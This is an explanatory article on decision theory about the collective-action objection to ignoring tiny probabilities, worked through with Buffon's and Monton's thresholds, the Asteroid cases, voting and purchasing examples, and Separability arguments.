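# The collective-action objection to discounting small probabilities

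## What it means to ignore small probabilities, and how they add up

Discounting small probabilities means treating every probability below some threshold as zero when deciding what to do. Philosophers also call the view Nicolausian discounting, probability discounting or a de minimis view. The debate about it, in decision theory and ethics, starts from dissatisfaction with the standard theory of choice under risk. Discounting appeals most in cases where a tiny chance of an enormous prize threatens to outweigh everything else an agent cares about. The collective-action objection starts from the fact that many chances, each small enough to ignore, can together make an event almost certain. If everyone in a large group ignores their own tiny chance of preventing a disaster, the group may let it happen.

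### Expected value and its troubles

According to the standard theory, agents should maximise expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), compares two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. B is better according to the theory, and many people would agree. But the theory also ranks a charity with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives above A, because its expected value is also 10 lives. A donor who chooses that charity over A lets someone die and will almost certainly save nobody.

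The oldest case of this kind is the St Petersburg game. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version with a die in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728; Richard Pulskamp translated their letters in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 if it comes on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + …, and since each term is half a coin, the sum is infinite. A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any finite price to play, yet Cramer thought no sensible person would pay 20 coins. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, answered that extra money matters less the more someone already has. That works for money, but the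 prizes could instead be something that may not lose value in this way, such as days of happy life.

Pascal's mugging does not depend on an infinite sum. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if he gives some positive probability to every such promise, however large, the stranger can keep raising the offer until paying has the higher expected value, unless the probability falls fast enough to offset the larger promise. Peter Baumann has replied that it should fall faster than the promise grows. Whether it must always do so is disputed, and most people feel sure that Pascal should keep his money before they have settled the question.

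Fanaticism is the general view behind these verdicts. It holds that for any sure good and any positive probability, however tiny, that probability of some large enough finite good is better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same view recklessness and show why it is hard to avoid. In their example, a devil offers a dying person with one more year to live a trade for a 0.999 probability of ten happy years. Next the devil offers a hundred years at 0.999 times that probability, then a thousand, and so on. Each trade looks good because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers their probability by only a tenth of a percent. But after 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living through the night. To reject the final offer, one has to refuse one of the trades or deny that "better than" is transitive.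 Some theorists refuse a trade by limiting how valuable an outcome can be, and others by ignoring probabilities once they are small enough.

### Counting small chances as nothing

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this second course in 1714. He wrote that the fair price of a gamble is not always its expected value, because cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Cramer's appeal to the usefulness of money did not satisfy him. He thought people decline to pay 20 coins because they regard the loss as practically certain, and that their feelings about vast fortunes have little to do with it. Bernoulli also saw that his proposal needs a threshold below which a probability counts as nothing, and he thought nobody could set it exactly. Why should a chance of 1 in 100 count as zero when a chance of 1 in 99 does not?

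The modern defenders disagree about how strong the rule is. Nicholas Smith (2014) holds that a rational agent may ignore very small probabilities but need not. Smith lets the threshold vary between situations, and allows that it might not apply at all to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) makes discounting a requirement. Monton objects that people who maximise expected utility (value measured by the agent's own preferences) will in some situations very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason, and that because they have only one life, they cannot count on the long run to make up for their losses.

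The French naturalist Buffon gave the best-known argument for a particular threshold in an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translate in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He looked for a terrible event whose probability reasonable people disregard, and chose the death of a 56-year-old man within the next 24 hours. In his mortality tables, the odds against this were 10,189 to 1. Since a healthy man of that age does not fear dying today, Buffon concluded that any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero, whether the outcome is feared or hoped for. Daniel Bernoulli liked the method but suggested a threshold of 1 in 100,000, because the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death, so the chance for a healthy man must be lower.

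Condorcet set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 144,768. That was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought would keep nobody awake. Monton's threshold is far lower, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is of the same order as the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times running. Monton treats the threshold as subjective within reason, so this figure isn't meant to be correct for everyone. The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten billion, which matters a good deal once chances begin to accumulate. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, raises another difficulty, taken from Beckstead and Thomas. Wherever the threshold lies, a chance just above it still counts in full, so a large enough prize at that probability still beats any sure good, even though taking that bet hardly seems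 more sensible than taking one at slightly longer odds.

### Three versions of the view

A rule that ignores small probabilities has to specify what they are probabilities of. Outcome discounting, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, ignores each outcome whose probability is below a threshold. State discounting ignores improbable states of the world, including the state in which one's act makes the difference. Tail discounting ignores the best and worst ends of an option's range of outcomes, except to break ties. It keeps an outcome only if the chances of doing at least that well and of doing at most that well both reach the threshold. In each version, the agent then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

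Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 1,000, and the threshold for ignoring a probability is 1%. This is far higher than anyone proposes, but it makes the arithmetic easy. An agent who holds ticket A may swap it for ticket B.

| Number drawn | A pays | B pays | Outcome discounting of B | State discounting | Tail discounting of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | $100 | $100 | counts | counts | counts |
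| 501–504 | $0 | $100 | counts | ignored | counts |
| 505–508 | $0 | $50 | ignored | ignored | counts |
| 509–999 | $0 | $0 | counts | counts | counts |
| 1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | ignored | ignored | ignored |

Ticket A has an expected value of $50 and ticket B one of $1,050.60, nearly all of it from the single number that pays $1 million. All three versions ignore that number, but they differ on B's smaller improvements. Outcome discounting counts the numbers 501 to 504. Their combined probability is only 0.4%, but they pay $100, and B's overall chance of paying $100 is more than 50%. State discounting ignores each group of numbers on which the two tickets differ, because each is too improbable, and so treats the tickets as equal. The $50 prize is also improbable, so outcome discounting drops it, whereas tail discounting keeps it because it lies in the middle of B's range of outcomes. Outcome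 and tail discounting both value B at about 65 cents more than A.

The distinction matters because one person's contribution to a common effort often makes only a small change to the probability of an outcome that is already likely or unlikely for other reasons. State discounting can ignore that change where the other two versions count it, so an objection about small contributions does not apply equally to all three.

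Each version has defects. Outcome discounting depends on how finely one describes outcomes, since every outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. Kosonen's remedy is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome. Outcome discounting also rates a ticket with a tiny chance of $1,000,000 no higher than a blank one. Using the ignored chances to break ties fixes that case, but Kosonen constructs others in which the revised rule still prefers an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Some forms of state discounting rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Tail discounting avoids these results, and Kosonen finds it among the more plausible versions. However, it leaves agents open to a money pump, a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have kept for free.

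### How small chances accumulate

Suppose there are n chances, each of which succeeds with probability p, and that they are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the others. Each chance fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Let p be 1 in 20,000, which is half of Buffon's threshold, and let n be 100,000. The probability that all the chances fail is 0.99995 raised to the power 100,000, or about 0.7%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. Someone who applies Buffon's rule to each chance separately rounds each one to zero and gets a total of zero, while someone who combines the chances first finds that at least one success is close to certain. About 13,900 such chances are enough to make the probability of at least one success 50%.

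The same formula applies at a lower threshold, but an agent must neglect more chances before the total becomes serious. At Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, eight billion independent chances, roughly one for every person alive, add up to a probability of about 4 in a million. It would take about 1.4 quadrillion such chances to reach even odds. The objection's relevance to real life therefore depends heavily on the threshold, although a critic who wants only a counterexample in principle can always imagine more agents.

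How small chances add up depends just as much on how they are related. In a raffle with 20,000 tickets and one prize, only one ticket can win, so the tickets' chances add. Holding 10,000 tickets gives a 50% chance of the prize and holding all 20,000 makes it certain, whereas 20,000 independent chances of the same size give about a 63% chance of at least one success. At the other extreme, all the chances depend on one fact. Suppose 100,000 people each pay the same mugger, and each thinks there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that the mugger has magical powers and will reward everyone. If the powers are real, everyone is rewarded, and otherwise nobody is. However many people pay, the chance that at least one is rewarded stays at 1 in 20,000, and only the total possible reward grows. Many real risks fall between these cases, with some shared causes and some separate ones, which is why Kosonen says that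 accumulation needs chances that are "sufficiently independent".

Small chances can add up in three ways. They can add up over one agent's choices, as in Buffon's own lottery example. He imagined a man who buys a ticket every day at odds of 1 in 10,000, and offered to bet at even odds that the man would die before he won. But the daily chances are independent, and a man who kept buying for twenty years would have about a 52% chance of winning at least once. Small chances can also add up over many agents, as when the crews of many asteroid defences each have a tiny chance of stopping the same asteroid. And they can add up over many people affected by one act. Someone who fires a gun into the air above a crowd puts each person at negligible risk, but will quite probably hit somebody.

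## The objection: agents who ignore tiny chances can together neglect a large one

Derek Parfit warned against ignoring small chances in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He granted that it may be irrational to give any thought to a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But he thought a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people, and that nobody should ignore a small chance that people will take very many times. Suppose 100 reactors have 1,000 components each, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. The engineers then take that risk 100,000 times a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe within ten days is about 63%.

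Parfit also named the structure behind the collective form of the objection. He called it an each-we dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's own standard, yet all of them together do worse by it. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two self-interested people each gain by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. However, Kosonen notes that even impartial altruists who accept the same moral theory can face an each-we dilemma, so better motives would not prevent it.

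### Asteroid

In Kosonen's main example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many crews each have a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it, and if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Firing has a small cost, ε. A single crew faces three possible states of the world.

| | State 1: the asteroid hits whatever this crew does | State 2: this crew's shot makes the difference | State 3: the asteroid does not hit, whatever this crew does |
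|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Collision, minus ε | No collision, minus ε | No collision, minus ε |
| Do nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

The probability of state 2 is below the threshold, so a crew that uses state discounting ignores it. In states 1 and 3, doing nothing has the same result as firing but saves ε. Each crew therefore does nothing, and the asteroid hits, although together the crews could almost certainly have stopped it.

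Suppose that the asteroid is certain to hit unless a crew stops it, and that each of 100,000 crews has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. But the chance that a particular crew hits and all the others miss is then only about 1 in 3 million. If no other crew fires, the chance that its shot makes the difference is 1 in 20,000. Both figures are below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so a crew that uses his threshold does not fire, whatever it expects the others to do. A crew that maximises expected value instead considers how many lives its shot would save in expectation. If a collision would kill eight billion people, that is about 2,700 lives when every other crew fires, and 400,000 when none does.

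A crew that ignores state 2 would hold its fire whether the asteroid threatened one village or everybody. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that agents who exclude unlikely states become insensitive to how bad the outcomes in those states are. Monton openly accepts this feature in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holding that agents should discount very small probabilities to zero regardless of the utilities involved.

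Outcome discounting handles this case better because it uses the total probability of each outcome. If nobody else fires, a crew that fires has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of "no collision", so it ignores that outcome. But if at least two other crews fire, the total including its own shot is above 1 in 10,000, and the crew has a reason to fire. Outcome discounters could settle on everyone firing or on nobody firing, depending on what they expect of one another. Tail discounting gives the same results here.

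Kosonen gives a variant meant to raise the problem for outcome discounters. Many asteroids are approaching, and each has only a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, though at least one probably will if nobody acts. Each crew can target only one asteroid, and it ignores the collision it could prevent because that collision is itself improbable.

This variant depends on how the crews describe outcomes. With 100,000 asteroids that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting, "this asteroid hits" is improbable, but "some asteroid hits" has a probability of about 99.3%. A crew that destroys its own asteroid slightly lowers the probability that some asteroid hits. If the crews treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome, which is Kosonen's remedy for overly fine descriptions, they should count that reduction. The variant is therefore mainly a problem for outcome discounters who consider only the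 consequences of their own act and ignore what happens elsewhere. State discounters cannot avoid the original case this way.

### One agent's repeated choices

Small chances also add up over one person's choices. Many people think it wrong to cure a large number of headaches rather than save someone's life, but see nothing wrong in exposing a person to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's headache. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that these beliefs are inconsistent, because if we keep taking the tiny risk, someone will probably die. For example, a doctor who treats a million patients, each at a one-in-a-million risk of death, has about a 63% chance of killing at least one.

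In a related objection, Yoaav Isaacs argued in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that Nicholas Smith's permission to ignore improbable outcomes must either violate dominance or allow arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. A discounter can violate dominance in a single choice, such as between a blank ticket and a ticket with a tiny chance of a prize. High risks for little reward can build up over many choices. Someone who accepts one cent for a 1 in 20,000 risk of death, and does so 20,000 times, stands to collect $200 and has about a 63% chance of dying. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* also lists violations of dominance and the neglect of important outcomes as separate objections.

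The remedies differ too. Tie-breaking deals with the blank ticket but does nothing for the asteroid crews, because firing incurs a loss of ε and so the two options are never tied. Counting all the risks together would stop the person who collects cents, but it would not help someone choose between two tickets on a single occasion.

Smith, in a 2016 reply, and Monton both hold that a person's relevantly similar choices must be assessed together. If the total probability of some event over all those choices is above the threshold, the person should not ignore it in any of them. The cent collector must then consider a 63% chance of death rather than a 1 in 20,000 chance, and will refuse. Kosonen points out that this answer assumes rational agents can commit to future choices. Someone who cannot do so is in much the same position with respect to their later selves as one asteroid crew is with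 respect to the others.

It is also unclear how far the objection applies to Smith's own view. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) distinguishes two readings of that view. On the reading Smith prefers, the threshold for any gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of its least likely outcome, so an agent ignores nothing in such a gamble. Asteroid has only a few outcomes, so an agent who follows this reading would count the chance of stopping the asteroid. But the same agent may also prefer a tiny chance of a vast finite prize to any sure good, so this reading does not rule out fanaticism. The objection is a problem for people who apply one fixed threshold to every gamble, as Buffon did.

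### Having only one life

A common defence of expected value appeals to the long run. If someone takes the same gamble enough times, and the results are independent, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Monton replies that we each have only one life, and Wilkinson grants that this reply has some force when people are choosing for their own good. But in moral decisions, how well the world goes depends on the separate choices of countless agents, which together may supply the repetitions that a single life lacks. If all these agents maximise expected value, some of their gambles will eventually succeed, even if each one is very unlikely to.

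The number of agents needed depends on the odds. If each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, the inhabitants of a small town are enough to make at least one success likely. But if eight billion people each tried a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of success once a second for 80 years, independently, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only about 1 in 5 million. For bets like that, Wilkinson's argument needs vastly more agents than the Earth has, though Wilkinson suggests that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers.

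Kosonen adds that many agents' long shots together give a large chance of success only if the agents' chances are sufficiently independent. They are not independent in Wilkinson's leading example, Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, this research might make infinitely many blissful lives possible. Every donor's chance depends on that same fact, so however many people give, their combined chance of success cannot exceed the probability that the universe has the right structure.

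Wilkinson concedes that the reply to Monton is not decisive, because it remains somewhat plausible that agents should care how much moral value they themselves produce, rather than whether they follow a sensible policy for the group. A discounter who takes this view can admit that the crews in Asteroid do terribly as a group and still deny that any single crew had a reason to fire. A critic has to show that this discounter is wrong about what individuals should care about, and cannot do so with the arithmetic of small chances alone.

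### Votes and purchases

Voting is the most familiar case in which each person seems to make no difference. A vote is pivotal if the election would have gone differently without it. Parfit and others defended voting by arguing that a pivotal vote affects millions of people, so even a minuscule chance of casting one can have great expected benefits. Kosonen observes that someone who ignores minuscule chances cannot use this defence.

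The chance of casting a pivotal vote depends heavily on how close the race is. Suppose 1,000,000 other people vote, and each independently has a 50% probability of choosing either candidate. The probability that they tie is about √(2/πn), where n is the number of other voters, which comes to 1 in 1,250. If each instead has a 51% probability of choosing the favourite, the probability of a tie is smaller by a factor of (4 × 0.51 × 0.49) raised to the power n/2, which makes it about 10⁻⁹⁰. It is this small because the favourite's expected lead is 20,000 votes, while random variation typically moves the margin by only about 1,000.

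Real voters don't know the true percentage, and this uncertainty puts their chances between those extremes. For a voter who thinks every figure from 48% to 52% equally likely, the chance of a tie among the million others is about 1 in 40,000. *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), by Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin, used polls from the week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate that an average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. In the few states where a vote counted most, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. If the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing it about is worth $500. A discounter with Buffon's threshold treats that chance as zero, whereas one with Monton's must count it.

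Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, reaches a similarly mixed verdict about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has better expected consequences. It may require people to vote in a tight race with a great deal at stake, if one candidate is plainly better. But it will not always require them to vote in a lopsided race, where polls show that the candidates are far from tied and voters might also have picked the worse one.

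Voting is a weaker example for the objection than Asteroid. A vote's chance of being pivotal depends entirely on the other votes, whereas a shot has the same chance of hitting its target whatever the other crews do. Suppose the million voters at 51% all consider their votes negligible, and 99% of them stay at home. With 10,000 others still voting, the chance of a tie rises from 10⁻⁹⁰ to about 1 in 930, so even a follower of Buffon should vote. Discounters who can foresee one another's choices would therefore not all abstain, though they might do so by mistake if each expected a normal turnout. In Asteroid, a crew's chance of making the difference never rises above 1 in 20,000, even if every other crew gives up.

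The objection favours expected value over discounting only when each agent has a small but positive chance of making a difference and the stakes are large enough to make that chance worth taking. If no single vote could be pivotal, an agent who maximises expected value has no more reason to vote than one who discounts small probabilities. A 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of being pivotal is also too small, because even with eight billion lives at stake it is worth far less than the trouble of walking to the polling station. In an extreme case described by Hedden, infinitely many people each have a switch. If infinitely many of them flip their switches, everyone spends eternity in hell, and if only finitely many do, everyone goes to heaven. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person has zero probability of making the outcome worse, and an agent who maximises expected value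 has no reason to leave the switch alone.

Shopping may fit this description better than voting. Hedden defends an argument by Shelly Kagan that assumes suppliers adjust to demand in batches. Suppose every 20,000th chicken sold triggers an order for another 20,000. A shopper who has no idea where the count stands has a 1 in 20,000 chance of triggering the order, and so in expectation causes one extra chicken to be raised and slaughtered. A shopper who uses Buffon's threshold ignores that chance. Yet if 20,000 shoppers in a row each buy a chicken, one of them is certain to trigger the order.

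Mark Budolfson objects that slack in the supply chain can make the chance far smaller. In his example, a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be nearly certain that one purchase won't change how many he prints. Hedden replies that shoppers have no such knowledge of the world's chicken trade, and that not even experts could say which sales levels would trigger a change in production over the long run. If Hedden is right, each shopper has a small chance of causing a correspondingly large effect, and discounters who buy chickens collectively neglect that effect.

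### How low the threshold is

Which real-world chances discounters ignore depends on their threshold. Kosonen lists how much a $10,000 donation might reduce the risk of human extinction: by 1 in 33 quadrillion if given to asteroid detection, 1 in 50 trillion to pandemic prevention, and 1 in 10 billion to AI safety. A donor with Buffon's threshold ignores all three, while a donor with Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion ignores only asteroid detection.

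A high threshold can also let agents ignore the combined chance. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety, the equivalent of 100,000 such donations, would reduce the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the risk over the next century is 0.1% and that the money removes a hundredth of it. Kosonen regards the combined chance as non-negligible, but it is a tenth of Buffon's threshold, so a follower of Buffon could ignore it even after pooling all the donations.

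Monton's threshold is so low that if eight billion agents each ignore one chance just below it, they together neglect a chance of only about 1 in 250,000, whereas disaster is nearly certain in Asteroid. That combined chance is still eight billion times the threshold, and if everyone's life is at stake, it is worth about 32,000 lives in expectation. On Monton's view, a single agent who had the whole chance would have to count it, yet eight billion agents who have equal shares of it may all ignore it.

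The total becomes large again if each agent faces many such choices. If eight billion people each faced ten a day for fifty years, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be about 52%. Monton's rule about similar choices already applies within each of those lives, since one person's 182,625 chances add up to about 1 in 11 billion, well above the threshold. But the rule doesn't help when each person has only one such chance, because they have no similar choices of their own to combine it with.

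## The reply that choices should be judged together, and what it costs

A discounter who wants the crews in Asteroid to fire needs a reason for each crew to consider the others. Kosonen describes a rule that would require this, called collective difference-making. It tells agents to take other people's choices into account and ask whether all the choices together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Nicholas Smith and Monton already judge one person's similar choices together, and the rule extends their answer to choices by different people.

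### Two readings of the rule

On one reading, agents keep their threshold low enough that each-we dilemmas do not arise, and lower it further if one does. Suppose again that 100,000 crews each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, but now use a threshold of 1 in 40,000. The first crews have a reason to fire. But each additional shot makes it less likely that the next will be needed. Once about 13,900 crews have decided to fire, one more shot has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of making the difference. The other crews then hold their fire, and the asteroid has an even chance of hitting. For all 100,000 to fire, the threshold must be about 1 in 3 million or lower.

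Monton's threshold is well below that. But a critic can always imagine worse defence systems and more crews, and no threshold above zero is low enough for every such case. Lowering the threshold also brings back some of the long shots that discounting was supposed to exclude. An agent who uses a threshold of 1 in 3 million for every decision can't ignore a mugger whose story has a 1 in a million chance of being true.

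On the other reading, agents assess everyone's choices as one series, as if a single agent faced them all in turn. If an event's total probability across the series is above the threshold, nobody may ignore their own small part of it. The crews' combined chance of stopping the asteroid is about 99.3%, so each crew must count its own chance, which easily justifies the small sacrifice of taking a shot. The mugger's victims can still keep their money, because their chances are not independent and do not add up. This reading therefore preserves more of discounting's appeal.

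The reply also leaves several questions unsettled. Kosonen asks whether it only requires many agents to face such choices, or also requires enough of them to refrain from discounting. If only the shots that crews will actually fire count, and every crew expects the others to do nothing, the combined chance is 1 in 20,000. Every crew may then ignore it, and the dilemma returns. If possible shots count as well, a crew that knows it is acting alone must still reason from a combined chance of 99.3%, which the group will never have. Kosonen also leaves open whether the choices must be similar, and what happens when agents assign different probabilities to the same event.

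### Why one crew should care about the others

Kosonen considers four justifications for the rule. One comes from Alexander Dietz, who argues that groups, like individuals, have reasons to make outcomes better, even if their members have never coordinated and never will. If so, the crews together have a reason to stop the asteroid, and each may have a reason to do its part. The difficulty is in getting from the group's reason to the individual's, because a crew can agree that the group ought to fire and still ask why it should pay for a shot that, on its own theory, has a negligible chance of mattering.

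Julia Nefsky holds that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. For this to happen, the outcome must still be undecided, it must depend partly on whether enough people act in the same way, and nobody can be sure that enough will. On this view, the main reason to vote is that the better candidate still needs votes, although the result will almost certainly not depend on any one of them. A shot at an asteroid seems different, because a miss contributes nothing to another crew's hit, whereas votes add up to a majority. Kosonen points out that Nefsky might not apply the theory here, since Nefsky has written that cases do not seem to involve collective harm if each person has a tiny chance of triggering the result whatever others do.

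According to rule-consequentialism, people should follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule of firing at approaching asteroids would presumably qualify. But a discounter who argues this way must apply the same test to discounting. If general acceptance of discounting leads to avoidable disasters, the best rule may be to maximise expected value with no threshold.

Evidential decision theory comes closer to giving a single crew its own reason to fire. On this theory, the best act is the one that gives the best expectations for the outcome, conditional on the agent's choosing it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. If the crews think alike, one crew's decision to fire is evidence that others will too. If nobody would fire otherwise, then with Buffon's threshold the decision has to be good evidence of only two more shots, since three shots have a combined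 chance of about 1 in 6,700. But if the decision is no evidence of what the others will do, the best act is to do nothing. Whether the theory solves a real each-we dilemma therefore depends on how alike the agents are, and people who face the same choice often decide for quite different reasons.

### Whose choices count

Anyone who adds up the agents' chances must decide who the agents are. Kosonen asks whether small children count, or animals, or possible intelligent aliens or AI. Under evidential decision theory, others count in proportion to their similarity to oneself. Another option is to count only people engaged in a common endeavour, which would exclude aliens with whom we have no contact.

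Kosonen tests that restriction with a second case, Asteroid 2. Many planets each have an asteroid heading for them, and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of stopping its asteroid at a small cost. If there are 100,000 planets and each system has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, about five planets should survive if everyone fires, and the probability that at least one survives is about 99.3%. But the planets are not engaged in a common endeavour. A crew that considers only its own planet ignores its 1 in 20,000 chance and does not fire. If all the crews reason this way, no planet survives, so counting fewer agents brings back the each-we dilemma.

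Counting more agents has the opposite drawback, because with enough of them hardly any chance remains negligible. If infinitely many agents in the universe faced independent chances of some fixed size, at least one would be certain to succeed. A discounter who counted them all might therefore never be able to discount a small probability.

Nobody can say how many small chances other agents face, either. Many moral theories require knowledge that nobody has, but Kosonen sees a special problem for this one. Suppose an agent thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others face similar choices. If the agent ignores that possibility, the agent counts few others, and ignoring it seems justified. If the agent takes it into account, the agent counts many others, and taking it into account seems justified too.

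Collective difference-making also conflicts with Separability, the principle that the ranking of one's options does not depend on what happens in distant places that one cannot affect. In Asteroid 2, it implies that a crew alone in the universe should do nothing, but that an identical crew should fire if enough other planets face asteroids of their own, even though neither crew can affect anyone on another planet.

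### Dependence on distant events

Beckstead and Thomas argue that a wider class of theories depends strangely on distant events. They call a theory timid if it sometimes ranks a payoff above every larger payoff that is very slightly less probable. Discounting is timid because a very slight reduction can take a probability below the threshold. The following example applies their argument to outcome and tail discounting with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Let p be just below the threshold, let q be less than a trillionth of p but large enough that p + q reaches the threshold, and let N be a trillion times n.

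| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy, whatever we do | n happy lives | none | none |
| Our galaxy if we choose B | none | n happy lives | none |
| Our galaxy if we choose C | N happy lives | none | none |

Option C offers a trillion times as many new lives as B, with more than a trillion times the probability. But if we choose B, the total probability that n lives exist somewhere is p + q, so the discounter counts them. If we choose C, the only good outcome has probability p, and the discounter ignores it. The discounter therefore ranks B above C only because of lives in another galaxy that neither option affects. If that galaxy were certainly empty, the discounter would ignore both chances, and the tie-breaker would favour C.

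This argument differs from the objection about votes and asteroid crews because it involves only one agent, and nobody's individual choices add up to a collective failure. The two arguments also pull discounters in opposite directions. To avoid each-we dilemmas, discounters must consider strangers' choices, but Beckstead and Thomas object to theories on which distant facts matter so much.

Difference-making discounting avoids the dependence. Agents compare each option with what would happen anyway, and ignore tiny chances of making an enormous difference. Barrett (2024) favours this version of discounting in *In Defence of Moderation*, though the paper's defence of discounting does not rest on it. In Barrett's example, a donor can give to a charity that will save 1,000 lives for certain, or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But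 if there is also an independent 1% chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist anyway, that outcome is no longer in the ignored tail, and tail discounting favours the research. Difference-making discounting favours the charity in both cases.

It also disregards the distant galaxy in the table, because those lives exist or not whichever option we choose. But for the same reason, a crew that uses it in Asteroid ignores its own shot, however many other crews fire. Outcome and tail discounters do better in Asteroid because they consider the total probability of a collision, but this also makes them sensitive to distant lives.

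### Whether anyone can keep Separability

Discounters can reply that other theories violate Separability too. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, proves that Separability conflicts with the principle of stochastic dominance, which few decision theorists reject. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

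In the proof, lottery W gives 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but give one fewer life in each case, so W dominates both. By Separability, W nearby and W in a distant galaxy must together be better than X nearby and Y far away. Russell then links X and Y with an extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice W's number minus one; if it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery still has its original probabilities, but together X and Y always give twice W's number, which is also what the two copies of W give. The same result would therefore have to be better than itself.

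The proof assumes that enough extra value far away can compensate for a loss nearby. Anyone who accepts this and stochastic dominance must give up Separability, even if they reject discounting. Russell concludes that we should not trust our intuitions about Separability, though they are strong.

But discounters violate the principle in more cases. In Russell's proof, the distant lottery depends on the nearby one. Kosonen notes, drawing on Wilkinson, that people who reject fanaticism must violate either Separability or stochastic dominance even when the chances are independent. Wilkinson's example is our uncertainty about life in the ancient Indus Valley. For some pairs of options, people who reject fanaticism would not prefer the risky one if they knew exactly what had happened there, whatever it was, but stochastic dominance requires them to prefer it while they are uncertain. Wilkinson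 finds this absurd, but Russell shows that the principle these preferences violate, combined with stochastic dominance, also rules out fanaticism.

The conflict Russell proves also depends on prospects with infinitely many outcomes. If Separability applies only to prospects with finitely many outcomes, it is consistent with stochastic dominance, and together they imply fanaticism, given the same assumption about compensation. A discounter who keeps stochastic dominance therefore cannot accept even this weaker principle. Russell doubts that anyone can defend it without also defending the full version. Still, Asteroid 2 has finitely many outcomes if there are finitely many planets, so a discounter cannot use the conflict to excuse violating Separability there.

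### Assessing only the options one has

Some critics reject any appeal to groups. A reader commenting on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an online digest of Kosonen's argument, objects that a utilitarian should compare only the available options. A crew can choose whether it fires but not whether 100,000 crews fire, and the chance of success if they all did is not a feature of either of its options. The commenter argues that giving that chance weight requires reasons unrelated to how one's own options affect welfare.

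This is a serious problem for discounters who are also act consequentialists, because it removes their remedy for each-we dilemmas without helping them with the dilemmas themselves. A crew that maximises expected value also considers only its own two options, but it fires without needing the group's probability, because a 1 in 3 million chance of saving eight billion people outweighs the downside of firing.

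### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

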